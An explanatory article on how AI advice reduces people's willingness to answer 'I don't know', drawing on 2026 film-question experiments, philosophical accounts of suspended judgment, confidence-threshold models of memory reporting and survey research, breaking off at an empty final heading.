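# Judgment suspension in human-AI decision making: how AI advice changes people's willingness to say "I don't know"

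## What it means to suspend judgment when AI advice is present

In research on how people use AI advice, judgment suspension means declining to give a substantive answer to a question, for example by writing "I don't know". Withholding judgment is an ancient idea, but studies of AI advice have only very recently begun to measure it. In the preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) reported five experiments in which people answered six hard questions about films, and some participants had an AI system available. One question was what colour the turtle is in *Momo*, an animated film by Enzo d'Alò.

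Suppose three people are asked the question with an AI system's reply, "grey", already on the screen. One writes "I don't know" and has suspended judgment. Another ignores the reply, thinks of what turtles usually look like, and writes "green". This person has used independent judgment, which here means only that the answer is their own, though it may be a guess. The third writes "grey" and has deferred, which means giving the AI's answer in place of one's own. AI advice is any answer or recommendation from an AI system that a person is free to ignore, whether or not they asked for it.

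The grey turtle is a real reply from StepFun's large language model, Step 3.5 Flash. Marcoccia and colleagues used stored replies from this model in most of their experiments, three for each question. For the turtle, these were grey, yellow with black patterns, and green. The researchers describe the stored replies as incorrect, but their own answer key accepts green, brown or blue, since the turtle has a green body and a brown shell that glows blue when it uses its magic. A participant who saw the third reply and wrote "green" therefore gave an acceptable answer, but that answer alone doesn't show whether they deferred to the AI or made their own guess. "I don't know" is easier to recognise because it can be counted without knowing what the AI recommended or whether the recommendation was any good.

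### Two opposed uses of the phrase

Writers on AI also use "suspending judgment" in a looser, opposite sense. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) defines "suspension of critical judgment" as an internal tendency to accept an AI's conclusions or to challenge them too little. The paper measures this tendency by how strongly people agree or disagree with four statements, and a high score means that a person leaves the judgment to the AI. One statement is that the person could use the AI assistant's recommendation without independently checking it first. Another is that the person feels less need to evaluate a recommendation critically when the assistant sounds confident.

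The main finding of the 2026 experiments is that AI advice reduces suspension in the measured sense: people with access to it withheld judgment less often. In the looser sense, AI advice can increase suspension, and both effects can occur in a single response. Suppose someone who would have written "I don't know" about the turtle sees the AI's reply and copies "grey" without examining it. That person has suspended judgment in the looser sense, but there is one fewer "I don't know" to count.

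Deferring to the AI and suspending judgment are not opposites, because a person can do both or neither. The person who guesses "green" does neither, and nor does someone who checks the AI's reply against a still from the film before adopting it. If an AI system itself declined to answer, a person who copied that would be doing both. But the stored replies about films all named an animal, hairstyle, colour or vehicle, so copying the advice always meant giving an answer.

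The measurements also differ. Judgment suspension is calculated from actual responses as the share of questions a participant declines to answer, so someone who declines two of the six film questions scores one third. Mizrak and colleagues instead had participants respond to statements, after a task, about what they would be inclined to do. In that task, participants chose which of two countries had the larger population (Germany or Colombia, for instance) and could not answer "I don't know". A participant could therefore report completely suspending critical judgment without ever having had the option to decline a question.

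Press coverage has not always distinguished declining to answer from deferring to AI. TechRadar's *For humans, the capacity to say 'I don't know' is very important* presents the film experiments as evidence about critical thinking and people's failure to question what an AI produces, alongside the finding on willingness to suspend judgment. A reader could conclude that the researchers measured critical thinking, when they counted how often people declined to answer. The two behaviors need separate names, so "judgment suspension" here means declining to answer and "deference" means handing the answer over to the AI.

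### The state of mind and the words

Philosophers mostly use "suspended judgment" to mean a state of mind, whereas declining to answer is a behaviour. The question is how closely the behaviour tracks the state of mind.

Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that a person can believe neither a claim nor its negation without suspending judgment about it. Before reading this sentence, almost nobody had a belief about whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on July 24, 1967, but it would be odd to say that all those people had suspended judgment, because they had never considered the question. McGrath makes the same point in *Being Neutral* with rocks, which also lack beliefs but are not agnostic.

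Friedman argues that suspending judgment takes more than considering a question and having no belief about the answer. She imagines two readers who consider whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. Reader A sees at once that he has no evidence either way and suspends judgment. Reader B starts to think about what he knows of Friedman's life, but then the plumber calls, and he drops the question for good. B has considered the question and has no belief about the answer, but he has not suspended judgment.

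Friedman also argues that suspending judgment takes more than actively resisting belief. Someone with a horror of spiders may resist every belief about how well spiders see, merely to keep spiders out of mind, without thereby being agnostic about their eyesight. She also rejects the idea that suspending is lacking a belief for good evidential reasons. She imagines a man who is agnostic about Martians because he thinks there is no way to find out. NASA then announces a test that can settle the matter, but the results are not yet in. The man loses his reason for being agnostic when he hears the news, but he does not stop being agnostic at that moment. Something other than that reason must therefore make him agnostic afterwards, and since nothing else in his mind has changed, it must have been there before the announcement too.

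Friedman concludes that the failed accounts leave out an attitude, because the agnostic has a roughly neutral position on the question. She grants that she has not ruled out every rival account. She argues from how the rivals fail, since each counterexample describes a person who takes no stand on the question or who keeps a stand after the reasons for it are gone. Her conclusion leaves open what sort of attitude this is. It could be a belief about oneself, such as the belief that one does not know the answer. Friedman finds this plausible enough to mention but sets it aside because she thinks suspension is an attitude of its own kind. Other philosophers have defended the belief account against her. In a later exchange with McGrath, Friedman goes further and argues that suspended judgment is in effect a questioning attitude.

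Suspending judgment fits an open question like the turtle's colour quite naturally, because people can be agnostic about what colour something is as well as about whether a claim is true. Friedman allows that a person can lean towards one answer and still be undecided, so someone who thinks the turtle is most likely green may still suspend judgment. Psychologists use the term "answer threshold" for the level of confidence above which a person commits to an answer.

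Saying "I don't know" is good evidence of this attitude, but it can mislead. A participant who is bored, or who like reader B has dropped the question, may leave the box blank without having taken any stand (blanks count as suspension in the film experiments). Another may be fairly sure that the turtle is green but keep quiet for fear of being wrong. Philosophers disagree about how to describe this second participant. Flamini (2024) argues that one thing we call suspension of judgment is a mental act that does not imply neutrality and is compatible with belief. If so, a person can suspend judgment in one respectable sense while having a view.

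People can also suspend judgment without saying "I don't know". Someone with no idea may write "green" because leaving the box empty seems rude. The Irish Times' *The lost art of admitting what you don't know* (2025) describes a media-training technique for avoiding the phrase, in which the speaker acknowledges the question, moves to safer ground and delivers a prepared message. The same article describes someone who secretly typed a professor's question into ChatGPT and read out the answer as his own. A listener could not have told from his answer whether he was undecided, persuaded by the chatbot or bluffing.

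### The basic experiment

Experiments avoid part of this difficulty by comparing groups. In their first study, Marcoccia and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer the same six questions either without AI advice (the baseline condition) or with an AI system available. Everyone was free to decline to answer. People differ a good deal in how much they know about films and how readily they admit ignorance, but random assignment spreads those differences roughly evenly across the groups. If one group then declines much less often, access to the advice is the likely cause.

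Participants received the advice in one of two ways. In four of the experiments, they could choose to request it on each question, so the researchers randomly varied whether participants had the opportunity to consult an AI. Comparing those who consulted it with those who did not would be a weaker test, since people who ask for help may be the ones who know least. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries now do in search engines. Participants suspended judgment less often with either form of advice.

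Even with random assignment, a difference in responses may not reflect a difference in attitudes. Both groups include bored participants, but boredom can affect their responses differently. A bored participant in the baseline condition might leave the turtle question blank, while an equally bored one in the other condition types "grey" because the word is on the screen. Measured suspension would fall by one response, possibly without any change in attitude to the turtle. Response counts alone cannot rule this out. Confidence ratings from one of the experiments help somewhat.

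### When declining costs a correct answer

It is sometimes bad when people say "I don't know" less often. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that suspending judgment protects people from acting on false beliefs and is a precondition of calibrated reasoning, in which confidence matches accuracy. An honest "I don't know" can also prompt a person to look up the answer, or let a colleague know to ask someone else.

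But suspending judgment also means forgoing correct answers, and more of them when the advice is good. Suppose an AI system gets nine out of ten questions of some kind right, and a person knows nothing about the subject. If she copies its answers to ten such questions, she can expect nine correct answers and one error. If she writes "I don't know" ten times, she makes no errors but gets no correct answers. Unless a single error is very harmful, suspending judgment is the worse policy. If the system were right only once in ten, copying would yield nine errors, and suspending judgment would look like the better policy. Copying reduces suspension by ten responses out of ten in both cases, so the size of the drop doesn't show whether the advice was good.

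Deference can also be appropriate or harmful. Mizrak and colleagues distinguish appropriate reliance, where a person with a wrong answer switches to correct advice, from harmful overreliance, where a person with a correct answer gives it up for wrong advice. In both cases, the person visibly does the same thing, which is switch to the AI's answer. (Overreliance in a broader sense covers following any wrong AI advice, including by people who had no answer to give up.) People can also rely on advice too little. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, an account of a study of advice-taking, reports that decision-makers did better after receiving advice but improved less than they could have, in part because they gave their own judgment too much weight. Shaw, who studies what he calls "cognitive surrender" to AI, says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves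 individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that surrender is not inherently negative and that the issue is whether people know when the AI is helping them think.

Marcoccia and colleagues asked about small visual details in films that online text seldom mentions, so that the model would usually get them wrong. If the advice had been good, people could have suspended judgment less often simply because they were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The researchers argue that the poor advice rules out this explanation.

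That seems right about the tool, but less obviously right about the people, who had no way of knowing that these questions were chosen to make it fail. Someone who had found that AI systems mostly answer factual questions correctly had some reason to expect the same about a turtle. The design can show that deferring did harm in this setting, but not that it was foolish. The researchers note that they did not test whether suspension falls as far when the advice is usually correct and declining would mean losing good answers.

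## How people decide whether to answer or say "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI advice may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. They draw on older memory research, and the central model comes from Koriat and Goldsmith's *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (1996). One of Koriat and Goldsmith's examples is a witness under oath, who must decide for each question whether to answer or say "I don't remember".

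### From a candidate answer to a decision

Suppose someone is asked what colour the turtle in *Momo* is. She searches her memory and finds a best candidate, perhaps "green". She then judges how likely "green" is to be right, which Koriat and Goldsmith call monitoring. In the next step, which they call control, she compares that probability with her answer threshold and writes "green" if it is high enough or "I don't know" if it isn't. If nothing plausible comes to mind, her best candidate is a wild guess with zero probability of being right. Her threshold depends on how much she would gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one.

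Confidence and the threshold can vary separately. If two people both think "green" is 60% likely to be right, one may write it down while the other, whose threshold is 75%, says "I don't know". Two people with the same threshold may also respond differently if one is more confident. A fall in "I don't know" responses could therefore come from higher confidence, a lower threshold or both, and the count alone doesn't show which.

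Withholding answers only helps if a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. If someone gets half her answers right and gives each answer a 50% chance of being right, her confidence matches her accuracy perfectly, but she can't use it to choose which answers to withhold.

Koriat and Goldsmith score memory in two ways, because withholding answers affects the two scores differently. If five people were at an event and a witness correctly names three, she has reported 60% of the people present, and 100% of the names she gave are right. If she adds a wrong fourth name, the first score stays at 60% and the second falls to 75%. In a forced report, where she must answer every question, the two scores are always equal. In a free report, where she may decline, requiring more confidence of herself before answering usually makes her answers more accurate but also makes her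 withhold some correct ones.

In the model, people either give an answer or withhold it. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended it to cases where people control how general their answer is, so someone unsure of an exact date might name the decade.

### Experiments with free and forced report

In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took the same test twice. It had 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students wrote in their answers (recall) and others chose from five options (recognition). The first time, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate how likely each answer was to be right (forced report). The second time, they could skip any question without penalty (free report). One group earned a shekel for each right answer and lost a shekel for each wrong one, over a random sample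 of 15 questions. The other group earned a shekel for each right answer but lost ten for each wrong one, and every answer they gave counted.

When students in the recall version had to answer every question, they got 46.7% right. When they could decline to answer, and a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, 76.4% of the answers they gave were right, but they answered only 38.0% of all the questions correctly. When a wrong answer lost ten times as much as a right one gained, 88.1% of the answers students gave were right. They became more accurate by screening their answers rather than by remembering better, since only about 1% of answers changed between the two tests.

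Confidence predicted very well which answers the students would give. Across both versions of the test, they had rated the answers they later volunteered 89% likely to be right on average, and the ones they withheld 29%. Confidence was a better predictor of whether they answered than of whether they were right. Koriat and Goldsmith suggest that the students relied on confidence more than was warranted because they had no better basis for deciding. *Conversational pragmatics*, a later study of how people report memories in different social settings, also found a strong link, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.82 between confidence and the decision to report across four settings.

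With both tests, Koriat and Goldsmith could estimate a threshold for each student. They tried every confidence rating the student had used as a possible threshold and kept the one that correctly predicted the most decisions. The average estimate was 61% with equal gain and loss and 84% with the tenfold penalty, so students were more cautious when the penalty was larger. One threshold per student accounted for 92% of all decisions. This somewhat overstates how well the model predicts decisions, because the researchers chose each threshold to fit those same decisions, but the strong link between confidence and the decision to answer doesn't depend on any fitting.

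Koriat and Goldsmith also argued that researchers can't properly apply signal detection theory to free report. The theory is a standard way of separating people's ability to distinguish between things from their readiness to respond. *No Special K!* (2007) disputes this argument, using a version of the theory in two experiments on questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Both approaches include some kind of threshold, so researchers can use either one to ask whether AI advice moves it.

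A second experiment tested what happens when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Thirty students answered general-knowledge questions, including "deceptive" ones for which a wrong answer comes readily to mind. For example, many people confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia. In the forced report, students gave their answers to deceptive questions an average 32% chance of being right, but only 12% were. On ordinary questions the figures were 31% and 28%. The estimated confidence thresholds for volunteering an answer were similar, at 63% for deceptive questions and 68% for ordinary ones. In the free report, a right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so students needed to get 50% of the answers they gave right to break even. They got 75% right on ordinary questions and 21% on deceptive ones.

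The students had not become reckless about the deceptive questions. They applied roughly their usual threshold to confidence that told them very little.

### The threshold that earns the most

Let p be the probability a person gives to her answer being right, G the gain from a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one. Suspending judgment earns nothing. If she answers, her expected earnings are

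pG − (1 − p)L.

Answering is worthwhile when this is more than zero, which means that pG must be greater than (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, and so she should answer only if

p > L / (G + L).

When the film experiments had stakes, a right answer earned $0.10 and a wrong one lost $0.10. The threshold that earns the most is therefore 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. It depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so raising both amounts to $10 would leave it at 50%, although people might estimate p more carefully. To make "I don't know" the better response more often, an experimenter has to raise the loss relative to the gain. *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children's Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills* describes such a scheme, in which children could keep or withdraw answers they had already given. A right answer they kept earned one point and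 a wrong one lost three, so keeping an answer made sense when its chance of being right was above 75%.

For Koriat and Goldsmith's students, the formula recommends a threshold of 50% with equal gain and loss and 91% with the tenfold penalty. The students' estimated thresholds were 61% and 84%, so they raised their thresholds with the larger penalty, but by less than the formula recommends. One reason may be that nobody had to pay for losses with their own money, which weakens the penalty for a student who already expects to finish below zero. The film questions most resemble the recall test with equal gain and loss, since people write their own answers in both. In that group, the average estimated threshold was 50%, as the formula recommends.

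If people gain something for a right answer and lose nothing for a wrong one, L is zero. The threshold is then also zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. The no-stakes groups in the film experiments gained nothing for right answers either, so for them the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no threshold.

In both cases nobody has a financial reason to write "I don't know", so people who write it must have other reasons. They may think it dishonest to present a guess as an answer, or find "I don't know" easier to write than to think of an answer. Habit probably matters too. Koriat and Goldsmith note that people taking memory tests often assume they should be accurate, even when nobody has told them not to guess.

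The formula can account for some of these reasons if L includes the discomfort of being wrong and G includes the satisfaction of being right. Someone who minds being wrong three times as much as she enjoys being right has a threshold of 75%, even when no money is involved.

### Three ways AI advice could reduce suspension

Suppose the person who thinks "green" is her best candidate gives it a 30% chance and has a threshold of 50%, so without advice she writes "I don't know". After seeing the AI's reply, she writes "grey". At least three things could explain the change.

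She may have become more confident. If she thinks an AI system is usually right about such things, she might give "grey" a 70% chance, which is well above her unchanged threshold. Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, which didn't involve AI, offers a parallel. They compiled a set of questions that was as hard as the deceptive set but included many for which people seldom think of any answer. Their averages imply that students answered about one in seven questions in this set, compared with roughly a third of the deceptive ones. A plausible wrong answer can thus make people much more willing to respond, and an AI system can supply one for almost any question.

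Marcoccia and colleagues see a difficulty here, because advice that conflicts with a person's tentative belief should normally make them less confident and so more inclined to suspend judgment. This is reasonable for people who already had a belief, but many who would have written "I don't know" about the turtle presumably had none. If raised confidence is the whole explanation, people with advice should be more confident in their answers before they decide whether to give them, but at any given level of confidence they should suspend judgment as often as people without advice.

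Or the advice may have lowered her threshold for answering. She might give "grey" only a 30% chance, no better than "green", but now be willing to answer at 20%. A mistake may bother her less when she can blame the AI for it. If being wrong used to feel as bad as being right felt good, her threshold was 50%. If the advice cuts the discomfort of being wrong to a quarter of what it was, the formula puts her new threshold at 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. If advice lowers the threshold this way, people who get it should answer at levels of confidence where people without it write "I don't know".

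The remaining possibility is that she copied "grey" without considering how likely it was to be right. In that case she never compared her confidence with her threshold, so neither affected her answer. She could still give a confidence rating if a researcher asked for one afterwards, perhaps a high one. This explanation predicts that many answers will be identical to the AI's, and that people's confidence will be only weakly related to whether they answer or suspend judgment. Stakes would matter mainly by getting people to stop and assess the answer.

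All three could be true of different people, or of one person on different questions. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trust the AI, whether having an answer available makes committing to one seem less risky, or whether fluent wording cuts short the doubt that would otherwise make people pause. These correspond roughly to raised confidence, a lower threshold for answering, and copying the AI's answer without assessing it.

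In their discussion, they suggest a lower threshold as one interpretation consistent with their data. But participants with access to AI advice also reported much higher confidence in the one experiment that measured it, and a lower threshold alone would not produce that. Higher confidence could reduce suspension even if the threshold stayed the same. The ratings don't establish that explanation either, because participants gave them after each response, and someone may feel surer of an answer such as "grey" because she has just committed to it.

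### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding AI advice to Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure. They would randomly assign participants to answer with or without advice. In the first phase, participants would have to answer every question and rate how likely each answer was to be right. In the second phase, they would see the same questions again, with the same advice if they had it before, but could decline to answer. The researchers would then estimate each group's confidence threshold for answering.

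If advice only raises confidence, the group with advice will give higher confidence ratings in the first phase, and the fitted threshold for answering will be the same in both groups. If advice lowers the threshold, the fitted threshold will be lower in the group with advice, whether or not confidence also rises. If people copy the advice without assessing it, no threshold will predict their decisions well.

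The advice should appear automatically so that everyone in the group sees the same thing. When people have to request it, they make an additional decision that may depend on more than confidence. In *Metacognitive control processes in question answering*, Undorf, Livneh and Ackerman found that confidence was less closely tied to seeking help than to answering "I don't know".

One weakness of the design is that asking for a confidence rating makes people assess an answer they might otherwise have copied without thought. The experiment could therefore suppress the behaviour it was meant to detect. To test this, researchers could add groups, with and without advice, that go straight to the free report without rating their confidence. If advice reduced suspension much more in these groups than in those that gave ratings, a likely reason would be that people copy advice without assessing it.

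The order of the phases may also matter. In Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, students who did the forced report first had an average threshold of 75%, compared with 56% for those who did the free report first. Researchers would need to use the same order in both groups or randomize it.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a phased design of this kind on language models. GPT-4o first had to choose one of four options for each of 1,000 factual questions, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. The model got 63.7% right when it had to choose. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

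The fitted threshold, the confidence at which the model abstained half the time, was about 77%. The prompt may have influenced this number considerably, because it recommended abstaining to be safe and warned that some questions might have no correct option, when in fact every question had one.

The researchers also altered confidence directly in another model, Gemma 3 27B. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. They attributed about 67% of the effect to changed confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision to abstain.

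An experiment on AI advice would need to make the same division for people. However, Kumaran and colleagues' measure of changed confidence includes the probability the model gives to abstaining, which is very close to the behaviour they were trying to explain. Asking people how likely their answer is to be right would avoid that overlap.

In the last phase, the researchers told GPT-4o what threshold to use. Its confidence from the first phase still helped predict when it would abstain. But confidence measured after the instruction reflected the threshold, so it was no longer a separate measure of how sure the model had been. This is a reason to collect people's confidence ratings before they can decline to answer.

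People with AI advice hardly ever suspend judgment, which makes their confidence thresholds for answering hard to estimate. If someone answers every question, any threshold below her lowest confidence rating fits her decisions, so nobody can estimate which one she uses. *The effects of distraction on metacognition and metacognition on distraction*, which estimates thresholds by Koriat and Goldsmith's method, had to exclude participants who answered or withheld everything in any one condition. Kumaran and colleagues likewise dropped a model that abstained only 4% of the time.

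Six film questions per person would provide very little data. A test of 60 or more questions would help, as would fitting one curve to each group instead of a threshold to each person. Making the penalty for a wrong answer ten times the reward for a right one would also give even people with fairly high confidence in the AI's answer a reason to decline to answer.

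## How judgment suspension is coded from responses

Participants in the film experiments typed their answers, and two of the researchers coded the responses by hand. A response counts as judgment suspension if it is blank, explicitly states ignorance ("I don't know"), or is random typing or something equally unresponsive. A substantive attempt at an answer does not count, even a tentative one such as "green?". Each participant's score is the number of suspended responses divided by six.

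Marcoccia and colleagues report that the two coders settled on this rule first and then agreed on almost every response. The few disagreements were slips by one coder, which the two resolved by discussion. The researchers give no agreement statistic and do not say whether the coders knew which group a response came from.

A high percentage of agreement can mislead when one category is rare. If 3% of responses are suspensions, as in one of the groups with AI advice, two coders who each labeled a random 3% of responses as suspensions would still agree on about 94% of responses. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It is the amount by which agreement exceeds chance, divided by the most it could exceed chance. If the coders agreed on 99% of the responses in that group, kappa would be about 0.83, which is good but less impressive than 99% sounds.

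Coders' expectations hardly matter for the main result. In the first experiment, 314 participants gave 1,884 responses, and the two groups' suspension rates differed by 29 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, coders would have had to misclassify well over 200 responses to produce that difference. The effects of stakes on suspension are much smaller, so coders' expectations could distort them more easily.

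The researchers also planned to check their coding with two large language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped the check because both models coded unreliably. They do not describe the errors, so it's unclear whether the models had trouble with hedged guesses or with something simpler.

A model trained for the job might do better. The US National Center for Health Statistics has one called SANDS, which HHS's *Semi-Automated Nonresponse Detection for Surveys (SANDS)* describes as a fine-tuned language model that is used alongside human reviewers. Five people each hand-coded 1,400 survey responses to help train it, according to slides from the FCSM, a US federal committee on statistical methods. They were fairly consistent in coding gibberish, "don't know" and refusals, but less consistent in deciding whether a response was a valid answer or unusable text. The film coders' task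 was probably easy too, because "don't know" is easy to recognize, and any difficulty was probably in deciding what counts as a substantive attempt.

### Six responses under three rules

Researchers could reasonably have chosen a stricter rule that counts only explicit statements of ignorance, or a broader one that adds hedged guesses to everything the 2026 rule counts. Here is how an invented participant would score under each rule.

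| Question | Response | Strict rule | 2026 rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on the pirate ship | (blank) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agatha's hairstyle | "I don't know" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour of the team's uniform | "white?" | No | No | Yes |
| Monica's vehicle | "sdfkj" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colour of the turtle | "maybe green" | No | No | Yes |
| Asenath's pet | "monkey" | No | No | No |
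| **Judgment suspension** | | **1/6 (17%)** | **3/6 (50%)** | **5/6 (83%)** |

The same person can be counted as suspending judgment on one of six questions or on five, depending on the coding rule, so a suspension rate means little without the rule. The difference between groups depends less on the rule, because researchers apply the same one to everyone. It would still vary with the rule if AI advice affected some kinds of response more than others. The AI's stored replies about films are mostly worded without hedging, and someone who copies "grey" has little reason to add a question mark. If people without advice hedge more, the broad rule, which counts hedged answers as suspension, would show an even larger fall in suspension than the 2026 rule does.

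Friedman's account of suspended judgment gives some support to the broad rule, since a person who writes "green?" may lean towards green and still be undecided. But that person has given an answer that can be right or wrong, so the 2026 rule seems better for measuring whether people decline to answer.

None of the three rules deals well with vague answers. Someone with no idea what Monica drives can write "a car". Under the 2026 rule this is a substantive answer, and the researchers' key accepts it as correct, although the full answer is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. Goldsmith and Koriat would see it as another way of handling uncertainty, by giving a less specific answer instead of withholding one. The participant avoids both a wrong answer and an "I don't know", so the suspension score doesn't reflect their doubt.

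### Careless participants

The 2026 rule puts honest ignorance and carelessness in the same category. Someone who types "sdfkj" may or may not know what Monica drives. Carelessness could also exaggerate the effect of AI advice, for example if a bored participant copies "grey" instead of leaving a blank. Marcoccia and colleagues excluded only duplicate submissions and mention no attention checks (questions that test whether participants are reading), so the data presumably include some careless participants.

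I doubt that carelessness explains most of the fall.

Leaving the box blank takes less effort than copying the AI's reply, especially in the four experiments where participants had to request the advice first. Carelessness can only explain the fall in judgment suspension if careless participants feel they must enter something, perhaps because they fear losing their payment, and find it easiest to copy the AI. Even then, typing "idk" would be just as easy as copying the reply.

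The experiments with stakes also give some evidence that people without advice weren't leaving blanks mainly out of laziness. If they had been, paying them for correct answers should have made them try harder and suspend judgment less. Their suspension rate instead rose slightly in all three experiments, although only one increase was statistically significant. This evidence is imperfect because wrong answers also cost money, which could have offset any extra effort.

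A reanalysis could show how much carelessness matters. Marcoccia and colleagues list their data as available on the Open Science Framework. Coders who didn't know which condition each response came from could sort the responses into blanks, random typing, explicit statements of ignorance, hedged guesses and firm answers, then compare each category between groups. SANDS uses similar categories. FCSM slides give "dfgjh" as an example of gibberish and "idk" as an example of "don't know", and treat blanks separately. The categories would need some adjusting, since SANDS treats "none" as a refusal, but it would be an answer to the question about Asenath's pet.

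In an invented example, people without advice suspend judgment on 36 of every 100 questions. They say they don't know on 26 and leave a blank or type randomly on 10. With advice, those counts fall to 4 and 2. Explicit statements of ignorance account for 22 of the 30 lost suspensions, so most of the fall would remain even if every blank and random entry came from a careless person.

Excluding everyone who typed gibberish would make the groups no longer comparable. It would remove careless people from the baseline condition, while equally careless people who saw advice might copy it and stay in the sample. A new experiment could avoid this by testing attention before anyone sees advice. That would also help with people who write "idk" out of laziness, whom no recoding can identify. Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis of this kind.

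### What survey research adds

Survey researchers have long argued about what "don't know" means, but the evidence mostly suggests that people who say it don't often know the answer. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, found that these responses concealed little partial knowledge. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research suggesting that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know" on a question with fixed options.

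"Don't know" responses also indicate how sure other people are. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys. The percentage of people saying "don't know" explained about half the variation between questions in the average confidence of those who did answer. This supports using a group's suspension rate as a rough sign of its uncertainty, at least when nobody has given the group an answer.

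But the rate depends heavily on how researchers ask. Ghassim, in *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses*, ran experiments with more than 32,000 people in ten countries. Offering an explicit "I don't know" option increased non-substantive responses most for knowledge questions. Correct answers fell as a share of all responses but rose as a share of the substantive ones, much as in Koriat and Goldsmith's free report. Ghassim concludes that the option discourages guessing and cheating but also leads some people to satisfice, or settle for an easy response instead of making an effort.

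Without a "Don't know" option, people may express ignorance in other ways. When the Pew Research Center asked Australians to rate Chinese entertainment, 40% of those without the option called it average, compared with 27% of those who had it. Some who chose "average" were apparently undecided or had no opinion. Someone who writes "green" for the turtle may also be expressing ignorance.

Follow-up requests also affect how much information is missing. De Leeuw, Hox and Boevé (2016), in *Handling Do-Not-Know Answers*, got the least missing information when they offered no "don't know" option, let people skip questions, and politely probed those who did. *Examining the effect of allowing an escape hatch in question scales* randomly offered a "don't know" option to some of 1,520 panel members answering six kinds of questionnaire, and the option's effects varied between questionnaires and response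 formats.

To suspend judgment in the film experiments, people had to type "I don't know" or leave the box blank. An "I don't know" button might well raise suspension both with and without advice. The increase might be larger with advice, because declining would then be easier than copying the AI's answer. An experiment could test this by giving the button to a random half of each group.

Asking people to rate their confidence after they answer may reduce how often they suspend judgment. In the one film experiment that collected confidence ratings, suspension without advice was less than half its level in the first experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the ratings may have encouraged people to guess. They dropped the ratings from the next experiment, and suspension was higher again. They didn't randomise who was asked for ratings, so other differences between the experiments could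 be responsible.

Studies cited in *Open ended survey questions* suggest that people skip open-ended questions much more often than other kinds. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* links people's willingness to answer them to demographic characteristics and the device they use. Someone may therefore leave a text box blank because typing on a phone is inconvenient, rather than because they are suspending judgment.

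People also differ in their willingness to guess. Jeffery Mondak and his colleagues argued that this partly reflects personality, and that offering a "don't know" option therefore distorts comparisons of knowledge between groups. Mondak and Canache (2004), in *Knowledge Variables in Cross‐National Social Inquiry*, examined whether differences in willingness to guess contribute to gender gaps in scores on a 12-item test of science and environmental knowledge in 20 nations.

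Random assignment keeps these differences from distorting the main comparison, but they complicate claims about who is most affected. If one group suspends judgment on 40% of questions without advice and another on 15%, and both drop to 3% with it, suspension falls by 37 points in the first group and 12 in the second. The advice may still have swayed both groups equally, because the first group started with more "I don't know" responses that could change.

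### Online samples

Marcoccia and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, found that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, chose "don't know" even when they had relevant knowledge, while people on two other survey platforms did not. They attribute this to the workers' experience with attention checks and other quality controls, which teaches them to avoid errors. Their comparison did not include Prolific, but if its users have learned the same lesson, they may answer "I don't know" more often than other people when they have no advice, which would leave more of these responses for AI advice to replace.

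Participants could also have looked up answers. The baseline condition offered no AI system, but nothing suggests that it stopped people from opening a search engine or chatbot in another tab. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record whether participants who overrode the AI consulted other sources. Baseline participants who found an answer elsewhere had less reason to write "I don't know", so undetected searching in that condition would make the effect of AI advice look smaller than it is.

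YouGov's *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government* proposes a question format that lets people state how certain they are of each answer. Its hypotheses are that people who can admit uncertainty will have less motive to look answers up, and that the gender difference in "don't know" responses will shrink. The film experiment with confidence ratings suggests a possible drawback, since people who can express doubt in a rating may stop expressing it by declining to answer.

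Some participants may be bots. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* shows, with videos, that bots created through prompting alone can complete three typical kinds of online experiment. The same researchers had earlier suggested that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets, but they now accept a critic's argument that their statistical evidence was insufficient. Bots built on language models would probably answer most film questions in either condition, making the groups look more alike, so they could hardly have created the large difference found between the groups.

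### Other ways to measure the influence of advice

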